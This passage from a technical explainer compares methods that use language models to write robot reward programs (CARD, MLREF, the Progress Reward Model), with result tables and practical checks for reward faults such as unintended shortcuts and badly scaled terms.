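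Most of Eureka's computation goes into training a policy with every candidate. Xie and colleagues suggested that evaluating the meaning of the code before training could reduce such computation. CARD, Sun and colleagues' system, does something close to this. One component writes the reward program and another evaluates it, using recorded attempts that the success test has already sorted into successes and failures. The evaluator calculates the reward each attempt would have received under the new program. If the successes don't receive higher rewards than the failures, CARD revises the program instead of training with it. CARD makes one request to the language model in each of two rounds, while Eureka makes 16 in each of five.

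Stated as a condition, a reward passes if

$$G(\tau^+) > G(\tau^-)$$

for successful attempts $\tau^+$ and failed attempts $\tau^-$, where $G$ is the return. The outcome can depend on whether the return includes discounting. The next table applies the condition to three of Text2Reward's programs, using movements described earlier. Each figure is the return of a success minus that of a failure, so a negative number means that the check would flag the program.

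| Program | Success compared with failure | Plain sum over 200 steps | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot door | 20-step pull with a slight slip; gripper held at the closed door | about +1,390 | +41 | −8 |
| Zero-shot door, strict meaning of "static" | 20-step pull; door left closed | +87 | −6 | −5 |
| Few-shot tap | 50-step push; handle held without turning | +400 | −14 | −7 |

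If the check adds up the rewards without discounting, all three programs pass comfortably, because the reward for an open door or tap accumulates over the rest of the attempt. If it uses the learning algorithm's discount factor, it flags the static bonus and the grasp bonus at both settings, and the few-shot door program at one. This kind of check should therefore use the same discount factor as training.

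A reward can pass the check even if a robot can't learn from it. A sparse reward, for example, ranks every success above every failure but gives an untrained arm almost nothing to learn from. A program that leaves out the door's movement but keeps the bonus for an open door could pass in the same way. The check is better at finding rewards that favour the wrong outcome. It would flag the Door Unlock program, which gives no reward for turning the lock.

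The check also needs at least one recorded success. If no policy has completed the task yet, someone would have to record a success another way, perhaps by steering the robot by hand.

The check misses the one-sided push on the tap because the success test counts both a push and a grasp as successes, and the check never compares one success with another. If a user objected to pushing and relabelled those attempts as failures, the check would flag the few-shot tap program, which gives a 10-step push a higher return than a 20-step grasp at a discount factor of 0.95. Someone who had only read the code might not expect this, because the program requires a grasp.

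### Keeping the terms that work

Eureka and Text2Reward rewrite the whole program each time, so a revision that fixes one term may spoil another. *MLREF*, from August 2026, keeps a pool of single reward terms instead. Each term, or module, has a name, a list of inputs, a description of its purpose and a few lines of code. The reward is a weighted sum of selected modules:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, m_k(s,a)$$

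In each round, the language model comments on the last training results without writing code. It then plans changes to the pool of modules, which can include adding a module, deleting one, revising its code, or replacing both its code and its description. Three versions of the pool go through training in parallel. The system discards any version that scores too far below the best result so far and merges the modules of the rest. If every version does badly, the system goes back to the previous pool and tells the model what failed.

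Two scores determine which modules the reward uses and how much weight each gets. One is the language model's rating of the module. The other is the correlation between the module's reward and the task score during training, allowing for a delay between the two. A small bonus for rarely used modules keeps the system from settling on particular modules too early.

This second score would probably have helped with the few-shot door program. The closeness reward rises early in training, while the door is still shut, so it would correlate poorly with a score for opening the door. The position term would correlate well, and the system would shift weight towards it.

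The same mechanism is risky for anything the task score doesn't cover. Suppose a module penalises pressing hard on a tap, and the score counts only how far the handle turns. If the robot presses harder as it learns to turn the handle, the penalty grows as the score improves, so the correlation is negative. The system would then tend to reduce the module's weight, even though the module works as its author intended.

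Liu and colleagues compared their system with Eureka and with RF-Agent, which searches a tree of possible reward programs. All three used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 80 training runs per task. Liu and colleagues divided the 17 simulated tasks into locomotion and manipulation, although the locomotion group includes some robot hands and a cabinet.

| Result | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
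|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalised score, 7 locomotion tasks | 2.135 | 2.625 | 3.288 |
| Average score, 10 manipulation tasks | 0.664 | 0.651 | 0.708 |
| Tasks with the best average | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Cabinet door (Franka Cabinet) | 0.397 | 0.701 | 0.997 |
| Block Stack | 0.116 | 0.139 | 0.313 |

MLREF's headline gains over the better of the two rivals are 25.2% and 6.6%. The 6.6% gain is fragile because three tasks (Block Stack, Kettle and Lift Underarm) account for all of MLREF's lead over Eureka in manipulation. On the other seven, its average was slightly or clearly lower. Eureka, a method from 2023, had the best result on more tasks than MLREF did. Each figure also comes from running only one final program with five seeds.

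The door result is more relevant here, and MLREF came near the maximum on that task. But in the ICPL study, GPT-4 reached the maximum without feedback in the best of five repeats, so the task doesn't require a pool of modules.

The study also removed parts of the system one at a time, on three tasks:

| Version | Ant (run fast) | Block Stack | Bottle Cap | Average share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
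| Full system | 12.47 | 0.313 | 0.987 | 100% |
| No pool | 11.51 | 0.085 | 0.988 | 73.2% |
| No calculated weights | 11.68 | 0.044 | 0.829 | 63.9% |
| No comments on results before coding | 9.58 | 0.057 | 0.639 | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o as the language model | 10.77 | 0.101 | 0.041 | 40.9% |

Removing the pool made a large difference only on Block Stack, where the full system's score varied widely (mean 0.313, standard deviation 0.244). On the other two tasks, the version without a pool averaged 96% of the full system's score. Asking the model to think about the results before planning changes mattered on all three tasks, and so did the choice of language model. This fits what Wang and colleagues found with their written list of common mistakes, which is that a prompt pointing the model to likely faults can help a lot on its own.

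MLREF's weighted sum can keep the conditions of a staged program if they are inside the modules. For example, a module for bringing a chair to rest could return zero until the chair is near its target. The conditions matter because adding up the expert rewards without them failed on the chair and the cabinets.

### Rewarding progress through subtasks

The Progress Reward Model, from October 2026, asks less of the language model. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have GPT-4o split a task into short steps such as "move to object" and "grasp object". In the same answer, it writes one function that works out from the current state which step the robot is on, and another, $\Phi$, that measures overall progress. The reward is then

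$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + b_t$$

where $b_t$ is a fixed bonus if the new state meets the success condition and 0 otherwise. The first two terms are the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, so they guide the robot without changing which policies are best. Only the success bonus defines the goal.

For a cabinet door, $\Phi$ might be 1 once the gripper holds the handle, plus the fraction of the target opening that the door has reached. Suppose the door is halfway to the target, so $\Phi$ is 1.5, and the gripper slips off the handle, which lowers $\Phi$ to 0.99. At a discount factor of 0.95, the robot gets −0.56 for slipping and +0.44 for regaining its grip. With discounting, these add up to −0.146, exactly what the robot would have got for holding the door still for those two steps. The slip therefore reduces the robot's reward only by delaying it, unlike under the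 few-shot door program.

This form also limits the harm from an irrelevant example. If GPT-4o copied "grasp the handle" into its plan for a tap, a robot that pushed the handle would miss some early guidance, but pushing would remain as good a solution as before. A user who does want a grasp, however, can't make it the preferred method by writing it into the plan and has to put it in the success condition.

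The formula also doesn't protect against bad scales. If $\Phi$ used the copied term 1 − tanh(5x) for an angle in radians, both $\Phi$ and the reward would be almost flat until the handle was near its target.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with Text2Reward and other methods on MetaWorld and ManiSkill tasks, using the same learning algorithm and five seeds for each method. Their method learned faster and did better on nearly all the tasks. On two of the hardest, taking an object out of a hole and setting a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the other methods' success rates stayed below 15%. The reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the policy also receives a numerical encoding of the current step's description as input. A policy trained with an ordinary Text2Reward program has to infer the current step from the state, which may not always be possible.

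### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | Training runs before the final one | What decides whether the robot succeeded | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward with feedback | One per round of feedback | A person watching videos | Force, wear and anything else a video doesn't show |
| Eureka | 80 | The task score | Shortcuts that score well |
| CARD | Few, because weak programs don't reach training | The success test | Flat rewards, and shortcuts that pass the test |
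| MLREF | 81 | The task score | Shortcuts that score well, and goals the score leaves out |
| Progress Reward Model | None | The success condition in the reward | Flat or badly scaled progress, and shortcuts that meet the condition |

All the automatic methods in the table take the success test or task score as given. They suit faults like the missing release on Stack Cube or the badly balanced door reward, where the robot fails and the score reflects the failure. With enough candidates, a search can fix such a fault even if nobody understands it.

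More searching doesn't remove a shortcut that passes the test, and may make it more common. If pushing a tap is quicker to learn than gripping it, a system that keeps the best of 80 programs will tend to keep one that encourages pushing. If the user decides that this matters, the repair is to change the test first and then the reward, so that the search can select programs that produce the intended behaviour.

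Of the methods here, only having a person watch the robot can reveal a preference nobody wrote down. It is also the slowest method, and the person may approve a policy after seeing one lucky attempt, as could happen in ROSETTA. It would be sensible to remove the obvious faults automatically first, then have the person watch only robots that already pass the test.

### Checks for a new reward program

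Some faults are easier to find by hand before training. If the prompt included an example, the first step is to compare how the example's task and the new task end. This comparison would have revealed the missing stage in Stack Cube.

The units of copied numbers also need checking, which takes only a minute. The term 1 − tanh(5x) falls below 0.1 once x exceeds 0.3. If x is in metres, the term gives useful guidance over the last 30 cm of a cube's path, but if x is in radians, it does so only over the last 17 degrees of a tap's turn, which is too short for a handle that starts 60 degrees from its target.

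Another check is to list the state changes that the goal requires, alter them one at a time, and see whether the reward changes. The table shows this check for four of the programs discussed so far.

| Program | Change in the state | Change in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| First Stack Cube program | The held cube comes to rest on cube B | 0 |
| Few-shot door | The open door comes to rest | 0 |
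| Few-shot tap | The handle turns from 1 to 0.5 radians short, no grip | 0 |
| Door Unlock | The lock turns | 0 |

Each zero means that the reward gives the robot no guidance there, and someone should decide whether it needs any. A zero doesn't prove that something is wrong. The few-shot door policy apparently came to rest often enough to pass the test without being rewarded for it, and someone who wants a firm grip on the tap might be content with the third row.

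Running the program on the same list of states also shows which lines of code never run, and ordinary software tools can record this automatically. After the first round of feedback, they would have shown that the +3 for releasing the cube never ran, and GPT-4 could have moved it to the right block instead of carrying it over into the next version.

Reviewing several full attempts after training is more informative than reviewing one, and it helps to list unacceptable methods beforehand. If the task is to turn a tap, these might include striking the handle or scraping the spout. A viewer can spot both on video, but checking for excessive force requires the simulator's record of contact forces.
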